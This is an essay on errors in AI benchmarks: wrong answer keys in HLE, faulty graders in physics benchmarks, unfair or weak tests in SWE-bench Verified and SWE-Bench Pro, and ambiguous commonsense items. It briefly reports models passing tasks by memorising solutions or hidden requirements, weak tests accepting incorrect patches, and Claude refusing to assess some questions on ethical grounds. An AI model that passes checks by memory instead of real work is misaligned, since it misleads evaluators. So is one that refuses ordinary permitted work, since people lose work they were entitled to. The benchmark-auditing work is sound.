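An entry test that admits only questions the models fail lets in questions with wrong answer keys along with hard ones, as with the ImageNet pictures that every classifier missed. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 40 have a wrong key, and the models answer five-sixths of the 960 sound ones correctly. The filter keeps the 160 sound questions that the models miss and all 40 with a wrong key, unless a model makes the same mistake as the writer. The share of questions with a wrong key then rises from 4% of those submitted to 20% of the 200 kept.

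More generally, let f be the share of faulty questions among the submissions, q the chance that the models fail a faulty question, and s the chance that they fail a sound one. The share of faulty questions among those that pass the filter is

fq / (fq + (1 − f)s)

In the example, f is 0.04, q is 1 and s is 1/6. Better models lower s but not q, so a larger share of the questions that pass are faulty. If the models miss only one sound question in twelve, a third of the questions that pass have a wrong answer key. Unclear questions accumulate more slowly, because a model can often guess what the writer meant, as many did on GSM8K. With s still at 1/6, if the 40 faulty questions were unclear instead and the models failed half of them, they would make up 11% of those that pass.

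Researchers had evidence of this effect well before HLE. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing language benchmarks with 18 different models. Their algorithm trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each example, drops the examples that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, not far from the 33% expected by guessing.

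Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI validation example when the benchmark was built, so Phang and colleagues could check how much people agreed on the examples that remained after filtering. Agreement was lower when a stronger model did the filtering. The examples removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model was used. Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, and Phang and colleagues leave open whether the remaining examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. But it means that the comparison between models comes to depend on examples that people dispute.

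They also found that filtering questions with a model lowers that model's score more than other models' scores. Nearly every model fell in the rankings on the set it helped select. A very low HLE score for a model that screened the questions is therefore partly due to the selection.

### Five minutes for an expert question

Human reviewers have to remove the questions with wrong answer keys that pass the filter. In the example above, if reviewers caught half of these questions and rejected no sound ones, 20 of the remaining 180 questions (11%) would still have wrong keys.

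HLE's reviewers were told to spend about three to five minutes on each question, and they didn't have to check the rationale in full if that would take longer than five minutes. This is very little time for questions at the limit of specialist knowledge. The physicians who checked MedQA averaged more than four minutes on ordinary exam questions, and the clinicians who judged harder questions reported a median of 29 minutes.

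The exemption also applies where a check is most useful. A reviewer can confirm a short calculation in five minutes, but not a long derivation or a claim that depends on a dozen papers. The harder the question, the more likely it was to enter the exam without a reviewer confirming its answer. Writers also had a reason to look for questions that models fail, and a writer who made an honest mistake in the answer key would see the models marked wrong, just as if the question were hard.

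The limit had practical reasons. Reading 13,000 questions once, at five minutes each, takes almost 1,100 hours of expert time, and at half an hour each it would take 6,500. The makers relied partly on checks after release, and Scale AI offered a bug bounty, a reward for reporting major errors.

### FutureHouse's audit and the makers' reply

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors in the answer keys while testing its agents on the exam's chemistry and biology questions. In July 2025 it published an audit that combined human review with AI analysis. About 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

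The 29% covers only two subjects, so it isn't an error rate for the whole exam. It also includes answers that aren't wrong in the sense used here. A misleading answer may be true under an assumption that the question doesn't state, which makes the question unclear. Checking a key against the literature is also less reliable for some questions, because published papers can contradict each other and a specialist may know something from unpublished laboratory work.

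The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, replied in a revised version of their paper that September. In their own audits, experts disagreed with the exam on 15.4% of the questions overall and on about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The makers add that the rate is 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting. Suppose each of three experts independently and wrongly rejects 5% of correct keys. At least one of them will reject a given correct key 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), but at least two will do so less than 1% of the time. Counting single dissents thus inflates the error rate. Requiring several dissents can understate it on an exam like this one, where perhaps only one of the three experts has worked on the exact topic and knows that the key is wrong. Even the makers'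 lower figure is more than twice the estimated rate for MMLU, which was not built from questions that models got wrong.

### Problem, answer and rationale

In February 2026 another team released HLE-Verified, for which it sorted all 2,500 questions into three classes and repaired those it could. The judges were mostly researchers with master's or doctoral degrees in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science. They came from two outside suppliers, and the team's own specialists settled disagreements. Reviewers with doctoral-level expertise rechecked complex or contested cases.

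The team judged each question's problem, answer and rationale separately, using a list of 19 kinds of fault, with five for the problem, ten for the rationale and four for the answer. Separate judgments matter because a bad rationale doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. One question asks what snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, eat in the wild. One argument about its answer is that no snakefly has ever been found in New Zealand, so there can be no record of them feeding on species there. That premise is false, because according to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand, though the insects never became established. It may still be true that no such feeding record exists.

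In Stage I, experts decided whether the problem and the answer were each sound. Models also tried to solve the question, up to eight times, and another prompt compared their answers with the key. If several strong models kept failing, the experts might look at the question again. Agreement between the models and the key didn't count as proof that the key was right. To pass, a question needed positive evidence that the problem was well posed and the answer correct, not just the absence of a known fault. A flawed rationale didn't disqualify a question unless it pointed to a hidden assumption or conflicted with the answer.

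Stage II dealt with the rest. Two expert teams worked independently on each repairable question. They corrected the problem, then the solution, then the answer, and noted their changes. Models could propose further repairs. The team's specialists then chose one version or combined several, making as few changes as possible and keeping what the question was meant to test. If a repair would have changed that purpose, they marked the question as not repairable. They set aside any question they still couldn't settle, and noted the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

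| Class | What it means | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| verified | problem and answer passed Stage I | 668 | 26.7% |
| revised | experts repaired the question and certified the result | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| uncertain | the experts couldn't establish whether it is valid | 689 | 27.6% |

Some questions in the revised class needed changes only to the rationale, which is not used in scoring, and many in the uncertain class may be sound. It therefore doesn't follow that 73% of the exam is faulty.

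The size of the uncertain class probably also depends on which experts were available to judge. Among the questions that failed Stage I, the experts accepted more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but only 22% to 27% of those in engineering and in the humanities and social sciences. They marked most of the rest in those two groups as uncertain rather than wrong, and the judges' listed fields include neither engineering nor the humanities. Physics is an exception, since the team included physicists but still accepted only 30% of the problem statements and was unsure about most of the others.

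Among the questions the judges could reach a verdict on, the answer was at fault more often than the problem. Of the answers to these questions, 36.8% were invalid in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine. Experts usually faulted an answer for being incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted. Incorrectness accounted for about 70% of the answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

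### Four repairs

Some flawed questions can be repaired by changing only the answer key. One question describes a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and asks where the damage is. The original answer was the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The new answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

Other questions need new numbers. In one chemistry problem, the solver must identify a lipid from the mass of a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules. The original masses had no consistent solution, so no answer could be right. In the repaired version, the complex has a mass of 101,553 daltons. Each protein accounts for 32,350 daltons and each lipid for 1,501, which fits cardiolipin.

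In a physics question about excitons (bound pairs of an electron and a hole in a semiconductor), the original solution confused three energies and gave a negative value for one that must be positive. The revised binding energies are 2 eV for the lowest state and 0.08 eV for the third. These match the standard formula for a two-dimensional material, where the binding energy of state n is R/(n − ½)². With R = 0.5 eV, the formula gives 0.5/0.25 = 2 eV and 0.5/6.25 = 0.08 eV.

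The fourth repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models, a small draft model proposes words and the main model accepts or rejects them. The question is what share of proposals the main model should accept if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips carry out the two models' calculations slightly differently and the results can differ by tiny amounts. The team changed it to exactly 1, since the acceptance probability is the ratio of two identical probabilities. That is correct in theory, but the original writer may have wanted to test knowledge of real hardware, where "less than 1" is defensible. The question would be clearer if it specified theory or practice. Because the team changed the key but not the wording, experts who have real hardware in mind could still dispute the answer.

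### Higher scores, and easier questions

The team tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the questions without images, running each question five times and averaging the results. Most gained between 7 and 10 percentage points on the full set. On questions whose problem or answer the experts had changed, the gains were 30 to 40 points. The table shows five of the models. Its last column isn't in the published results but can be calculated from them.

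| Model | All questions: original | All questions: revised | Changed questions: original | Changed questions: revised | Unchanged questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
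| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

If a model's score on unchanged questions stays the same, its overall gain is its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the set. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 overall, so they make up about 26% of the set. The calculation gives the same share for four other models in the table, but 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 24% for Qwen3-Max, so something besides the repairs must have differed between those models' scores before and after.

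The 26% share is well above the makers' 15.4%, but the two figures measure different things. Some changes only corrected notation. In computer science, notation errors account for 95% of the faults found in problem statements, and models can often interpret a question correctly despite a formatting error. This is probably one reason they already matched the original key on 8% to 20% of the changed questions.

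After the repairs, the changed questions are easier than the others. Grok 4.1 answers 43% of them correctly, compared with 24% of the unchanged ones. This is expected from how HLE selected its questions. A sound question had to be too hard for the models to be included, but a question with a wrong answer key could get in even if it was easy, so it may be easy to answer once the key is corrected.

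A less welcome explanation is that the repairs favour the answers that models tend to give. The prompts for Stage II include earlier model responses and ask a model to suggest a corrected answer. People made the final decision, but a specialist who sees several models agree on an answer may be more willing to accept it, just as clinicians moved towards GPT-4's answer when they could see it. The unchanged questions also include many from the uncertain class, some of which presumably still have wrong answer keys that lower scores. Having experts solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer could show how much each explanation contributes.

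### Confidence on flawed questions

The models also gave a confidence level for each answer. The team used these to calculate calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its actual success rate. A model that gives 80% confidence on many questions and gets 80% of them right has an error of zero. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 70 to 28.

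Most of this improvement need not require the models' confidence to change. When a model is sure of a correct answer and the key is wrong, the scoring program records a confident mistake, which becomes a confident success once the key is corrected. HLE's wrong keys therefore made models look more overconfident than they were.

Repairing errors in problem statements raised the models' average confidence on those questions by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model, but average confidence on the full set hardly changed. Low confidence might therefore help to find questions with missing or contradictory information, though a difference of a few points is a weak signal. It can't reveal a wrong answer key, because the model never sees the key and correcting it leaves the prompt unchanged. A confident answer that doesn't match the key is a better warning of that error.

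### What each remedy costs

Removing the changed questions instead of repairing them would also have raised the scores. By the calculation above, Grok 4.1 scores 20% on the original exam, 24% if the changed questions are removed and 29% if they are repaired. Gemini 3 Pro scores 40%, 48% and 48%. Its lead over Grok is 20 points on the original exam, 24 after removal and 19 after repair. The results differ because the changed questions would be easier than average once repaired, and including them raises weaker models' scores the most.

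Removing the uncertain questions would also cut a large part of engineering and the humanities, leaving an exam weighted towards subjects that the judges knew. HLE-Verified argues that including a flawed question distorts scores, whereas leaving out a sound one only reduces coverage. That is true when the omitted questions resemble the rest, but here they don't. HLE-Verified publishes the uncertain questions under a separate label, which at least lets other specialists return some of them to the test.

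*GAIA-Verified* follows a stricter policy for GAIA, a test of AI assistants on practical tasks, many of which require searching the web. Of its 165 validation tasks, 27 were defective. The audit removed 18, corrected the answer key for the other 9 and never rewrote a question. Some of the keys had been right when written, but the web pages behind them had since changed or disappeared. Because the wording stayed the same, a model's saved answers can still be scored on the 147 remaining tasks. However, the audit removed 11% of the tasks, and making the questions more precise might have saved some of them.

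Rewriting keeps the most questions but requires the most trust in the editors. HLE's lipid problem was useless without new masses, and correcting them didn't change its purpose. Other questions may have been hard because the solver had to work out which assumption applied, and stating the assumption makes such questions clearer but also easier. Rewritten questions also need to be checked again, as the TruthfulQA repairs showed, and the models have to answer them again.

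Under all three remedies, published scores are no longer comparable unless the saved answers are available. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 39.0% on the original HLE and 46.8% on the revised version, and a reader who thought both scores came from the same exam would mistake the difference of about eight points for progress. Phan and colleagues also describe HLE-Rolling, a version meant to change over time. Its scores will need a date or version number, and two models will be comparable only if both took the same version.

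## Physics problems and coding tasks without answer options

Most physics problems and programming tasks have no answer options, so a judge has to consider which of all possible replies would be correct. The score depends on a *grader* as well as the answer key. The grader, which may be a program, a language model or a set of software tests, determines whether a reply counts as correct.

Let T now be the set of all correct replies and A the set of replies the grader accepts. Scoring is fair when T = A. As with multiple-choice items, T is undefined if the question leaves out something the solver needs. "Which positive number has the square 1/2?" has one answer, but a solver can write it as 1/√2, √2/2 or sin 45°, so the grader has to accept all three. A key can list a few correct answers, such as the primes below 10, but it can't list every form of a long formula or every program that fixes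 a bug. For such items, the grader needs a rule for recognising correct replies that aren't in the key.

### Three verdicts on a rejected physics answer

In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reported an audit of six benchmarks by physics faculty and graduate researchers. Three of the benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, draw on exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: the physics part of HLE, CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and CritPt, which covers research-level physics. The auditors gave each case one of three labels:

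- *Model error:* the problem is well posed and the key is right, but the model's answer is wrong.
- *Grader error:* the problem, the key and the model's answer are all right, but the grader rejects the answer.
- *Benchmark error:* the problem statement or the key is defective.

A poor answer to a defective question counts as a benchmark error rather than a model error. A missing assumption makes a question defective only if solvers need it to determine the intended answer and can't infer it unambiguously from the text, so a problem about a ball dropped on Earth can leave out the strength of gravity.

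One CritPt problem fails the test. It asks for the lowest energy, to three decimals, of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a grid of interacting quantum spins, with every coupling strength J set to 1. It doesn't give the formula for the energy. Some physicists write that formula with Pauli matrices σ, others with spin operators S = σ/2. Each term multiplies two of these, and

S × S = (σ/2) × (σ/2) = (σ × σ)/4

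An energy of −8 in the first convention would therefore be −2 in the second. Both conventions are common and nothing in the text favours either, so the energy has no single correct value. The auditor repaired the problem by adding the formula with Pauli matrices.

Other benchmark errors are simpler. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance or speed. An HLE question about the angles between stars has −√2 as its answer key, but it asks for a ratio of two terms of the form 1 − cos θ, which can't be negative. The writer used the right formula but made a mistake in the last step, which should give 2 − √2.

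One grader error occurred on a PHYBench problem in which a rope ties three balls together and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the solver must find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6), and the key is √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key. PHYBench's grader measures how far apart two expressions are as written, and it scored the model's answer zero.

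### Counts and scores for six benchmarks

For the first four benchmarks in the table, the auditors reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in a separate run, so they couldn't find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. For the last two, they reviewed every question they had experts for, which was all 50 in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt. Each score is GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts, except the CritPt score before the audit, which is an average over five.

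| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
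| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The auditors reviewed 250 rejections in the first four benchmarks and attributed only 12 to model errors. Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules. UGPhysics, which adds a language model as a judge, had three grader errors.

The scores rose for different reasons on different benchmarks. In PHYBench, removing 13 questions could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score to at most 30% (26.5/87). The same calculation for PRISM-Physics gives a maximum of 18%. The rest of the rise on both must come mainly from the new grader, a language model that compares each answer with the key. In HLE, a score of 47.3% on 202 questions means about 95 correct answers. If all of these were among the 116 questions that remained, removal alone would have raised the score to 82%, more than the model reached. The HLE result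 therefore depends almost entirely on whether the auditors were right to reject the other 86 questions.

That is 43% of the text-only physics questions, far above the 15.4% that HLE's makers estimated for the whole exam. The auditors of these four benchmarks were physics PhD students. They saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system, either of which may have swayed them. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejections and chose the same label for 140 (71%). Of their 56 disagreements, 34 were between benchmark error and grader error, neither of which blames the model for the rejection. A third review settled each disagreement.

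CMT-Benchmark offers a cleaner comparison, because Ansari and colleagues used the same grader before and after and kept 49 of the 50 questions. The 26-point gain comes from repaired problems and keys. However, the repairs depended partly on the expert's choices. One question asks which of four statements about a model of magnetism are true. The key was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b). The expert found that (b) is true if no outside field acts along the magnet's axis. According to statement (c), the correlation between spins decays exponentially with distance, but with the field on, all the spins lean the same way and the correlation levels off at a constant. The expert could have left (c) as a false statement, but the repair subtracts the constant, which makes (c) true. The new key is (a), (b) and (c).

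CritPt shows the largest gain of any expert-written benchmark, and that gain is the hardest to explain. Its official keys are secret, so each auditor solved the assigned problems and wrote new keys. With these keys and the original problem statements, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited problems, and repairing the statements added only about five points. The published score of 32.3% means about 23 solved problems out of 70. Even if all 23 were among the 56, that would be only about 40%. Most of the gain must therefore come from different keys, grading or running conditions, and nobody outside the project can tell which without the official keys. Only one auditor worked on each problem, and auditors could use AI tools, so a key could contain a mistake that a tool shared with the tested model. Ansari and colleagues cite a separate audit that gives some independent support for the higher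 score. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

Some failures on the corrected questions look like real model errors. The answer to one HLE problem is the sum of three numbers. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right numbers (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead.

### How a hidden test rejects a correct program

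Coding benchmarks don't compare a model's output with a stored answer, because many different programs can do the same job. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a project's code and an issue, which is a bug report or request that the developers have since resolved. It has to write a patch, or change to the code, that resolves the issue. Hidden tests grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

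The tests come from the developers' own solution, the *gold patch*. They therefore may depend on choices that another programmer had no reason to make. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for diagrams that show the types of variables. The developers put part of their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, and the hidden test file begins by importing it:

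1. A model writes a patch that produces the right diagrams but gives its function another name.
2. The grader loads the test file, and Python looks for `get_annotation`.
3. Python finds no such function and stops with an import error.
4. The tests in that file never run, so the patch fails without anything having checked its diagrams.

Here the tests accept only some of the correct programs. A test can also contradict the task, so that no correct program passes. In a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark built in a similar way, the program must write out the entries of a table of contents. The prompt specifies the spacing and shows one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly fails.

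*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, found a test that expects the wrong result, as a wrong answer key would. The task's rule should be true when a value is not in a list, but the test checks the value 3 against the list 5, 3.14159 and 4 and expects "false". The benchmark had copied the test from a version of the project that still contained the bug.

Weak tests cause the opposite fault by accepting incorrect programs. The same audit describes a task in which users should be able to register on a website without an email address, but both tests supply one, so a patch that still requires an address can pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites work that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. The added tests rejected about 20% of the patches from the top 30 submissions that the original tests had accepted.

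### What the 2024 screening missed

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to keep only fair tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each. They rated the issue description and the tests separately, from 0 (no problem) to 3 (unusable). According to OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, they had to judge whether "all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests". They could read the issue but not the discussion below it, since the models wouldn't see that either.

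OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three developers gave it a rating of 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers flagged 61.1% of all tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, many for both. One excluded task required a warning message to match exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion models can't access. OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new benchmark, up from 16% of the original. The new benchmark's tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

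OpenAI gave up the benchmark on February 23, 2026. It had taken the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had narrow tests, which enforce details of the gold patch, such as the name `get_annotation`.
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for features that the description doesn't mention. In one task, the developers had fixed three issues at once. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.
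- 5.1% had other faults.

These 82 or so tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, and in 2024 none of the three developers who read each one rated it 2 or 3. They were looking for the right faults, since their instructions specifically warned about tests that rely on a function name or error message missing from the issue. But they had to imagine other solutions while looking at the gold patch, which probably made its choices seem natural. By 2026, reviewers could instead look at failed attempts by strong models to see what other reasonable solutions look like.

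The other reason for the decision was contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the models' training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the gold patch. A model can also memorise the solution to a fair task, so contamination isn't a fault in the item. But it does more damage when the tests are unfair, because a model may be able to pass them only by memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software introduced it.

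### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its builders had added lists of requirements to the issue descriptions to tell models more about what the tests check. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this makes a task less ambiguous but also changes it, because the solver now works from a curated specification instead of the original issue.

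Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the prompts, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had these checked in two separate ways.

In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task. They could run the tests, examine failed attempts and check whether conventions in nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

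In the other, five software engineers judged each task after training on fault categories and borderline cases. They formed a view from the prompt, the tests and the gold patch before seeing any of the automated analysis, and passed disputed cases on for further review. They found 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

Both reviews used four main categories. They call narrow tests *overly strict tests* and wide tests *underspecified prompts*. *Low-coverage tests* let incomplete solutions pass, and a *misleading prompt* suggests the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests, as the prompt about spacing does.

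The engineers' categories overlapped with those of the agent review in 74% of cases. The engineers were more likely than the agent review to call a task broken and to find several faults in it. The largest difference was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task, but doesn't explain why they then counted 249 broken tasks instead of all 286.

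A model can pass a broken task. The best model passed 587 of the public tasks (80.3%). If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agent review's lower count of broken tasks, it passed at least 56. Some of these passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests failed to catch. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

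OpenAI says it checks coding tasks because it uses coding scores in safety and deployment decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. In 2024, the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the framework's medium risk level for autonomous models. Tests that reject correct programs can make a model seem less capable, and so less risky, than it is. Low-coverage tests have the opposite effect because they can accept incorrect programs. OpenAI warns that such errors can distort research priorities and misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

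In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its verdicts on individual tasks. Without them, other researchers can't simply drop the broken tasks. In October 2026, another team released a repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). The team's 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on problems that AI agents had flagged across all 731 tasks. They discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391 of the remaining 642. They checked repairs by having the tasks solved again without reference to the existing solutions. The team changed or removed about two-thirds of the benchmark, but it also made the tests harder to cheat, so this share isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%.

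A program can also provide direct evidence that a test is too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 coding tasks used for training. For each suspected fault, AI agents wrote a patch that followed the description but differed from the gold patch in the doubtful detail, and the fault counted only if the tests rejected that patch. The audit found such faults in 1,091 tasks, and agents built on two different companies' models agreed on 963 of them. Running the tests proves that they reject the patch, but someone still has to judge whether the patch does what the description asks.

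## Commonsense questions with several plausible answers

Questions about everyday life often have less definite answers than fully specified physics problems or coding tasks. A falling wine glass will probably break, but it could bounce if it lands on a trampoline. Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* to argue that such questions usually have no single correct answer, only answers that are more or less plausible. On this view, a judge who has to say whether none, one or several of the options are correct must turn degrees of plausibility into a yes-or-no decision about each option.

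The number of correct answers depends on how plausible an option must be to count as correct. Suppose people rate three options for plausibility from 1 to 5, and the averages are 4.8, 4.2 and 3.6. All three options are correct if the minimum is 3, two are correct if it is 4, and one is correct if it is 4.5. So the question is a multiple-answer item under the first two cutoffs but can be a valid item under the third.

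Benchmark builders avoid choosing a plausibility cutoff by asking for the most plausible option. Unless two options tie, exactly one option is the most plausible, even when it is only slightly more plausible than the next or when every option is poor.

### Rating each option separately

Palta and colleagues sampled 125 questions from each of two benchmarks. Each Social IQa question is about a social situation and has three options, while each CommonsenseQA question is about general everyday knowledge and has five. Five people rated each option as impossible (1), technically possible (2), plausible (3), likely (4) or very likely (5). They saw the question with only that option, and nobody rated two options of the same question, so the other options couldn't influence a rating. In a separate task, five to ten people saw each question with all its options and chose the best one.

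In one Social IQa question, Ash retakes a failed test and does better, and the solver has to say how Ash will feel:

| Option | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest average rating, but the answer key has a different answer. Ash could easily feel all three. The order also depends on very few people. If the person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5, "relieved" would have tied with "proud".

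The top-rated option differed from the key on 28 of the 125 questions in each benchmark, or 22.4%. Palta and colleagues read all 56. The most common problems were ambiguity, where the solver has to assume something to choose an answer, and options that didn't fit the question. They also read 56 other questions and found no prominent problem in the vast majority.

When people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the key on more than 87% of all the questions, and on about 70% of those the ratings had flagged, so the 22.4% is not an error rate. Two options can both deserve a 4, but a reader who sees them side by side may still know which is more likely. The objection to single answers therefore applies to a minority of these questions. A mismatch between the ratings and the key is a good reason to have someone read the question, but it doesn't prove the key wrong.

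Palta and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-4. The table shows how often the answers matched the key.

| | Social IQa, flagged | Social IQa, other | CommonsenseQA, flagged | CommonsenseQA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |

Palta and colleagues' conclusion that the flagged questions hurt models more than people holds for Social IQa, where the average model loses 30 points and people lose 23, but not for CommonsenseQA, where the average model loses 19 and people lose 22. Judging from the percentages, each flagged group had only 26 or 27 questions, so one answer changes a score by almost four points. On the flagged Social IQa questions, Yi 9B scored 73.1%, well ahead of the much larger GPT-4, although the two did about equally well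 on the others.

### Several good endings in HellaSwag

The HellaSwag benchmark gives the start of a short text and four possible continuations. The texts come from video captions and the how-to website WikiHow. The key is the original continuation, and an early GPT model wrote the distractors. An algorithm selected distractors that other models often failed to reject, and people checked the results. According to *HellaSwag* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, people consistently judge the wrong endings to be incorrect or implausible. In the paper's opening example, a woman is chasing a dog to give it a bath, and the most plausible ending is that she gets it wet and it runs away again.

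Other items are less clear. One has the heading "Roof shingle removal" and begins with a man sitting on a roof. Two of the endings, in which he wraps a pair of skis or holds a Rubik's cube, are absurd. In the other two, he "is ripping level tiles off" or "starts pulling up roofing on a roof". The latter is marked correct, but both describe a man removing a roof covering. The marked answer is only what happened next in one video, which isn't necessarily the most likely thing to happen.

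*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. Claude saw which ending was marked correct. It judged that another ending was equally good in 21.1% of the questions, that no ending made sense in 4.1%, and that the marked ending was wrong in 3.7%. The share with several good endings was 31.3% among questions from video captions and 16.3% among those from WikiHow texts. BenchMarker, which also uses language models as judges, flagged a similar share of its HellaSwag sample for having several good endings.

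In a later version of the study, Chizhov and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had two people annotate 100 questions for comparison. The two people chose the same best ending for 86% of the questions. They also listed any other endings that fit equally well, but the overlap between their lists averaged only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical lists. Chizhov and colleagues considered these lists too subjective to use, though the overlap figure may depend on how the calculation treats questions for which both lists were empty.

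These results support part of the objection. People can usually agree on the best ending, but not on how many endings are good enough, so there is no reliable human count to compare with the model's count of 21.1%.

### Keeping only the questions with a clear winner

One response is to remove every question whose best answer is in doubt. Chizhov and colleagues did this, along with several other kinds of filtering, to produce GoldenSwag. They removed a question if:

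- the opening text or the key was nonsensical or ungrammatical, or a distractor had grammatical errors;
- Claude disagreed with the key, found another ending equally good or found every ending implausible;
- Claude refused to assess the question on ethical grounds;
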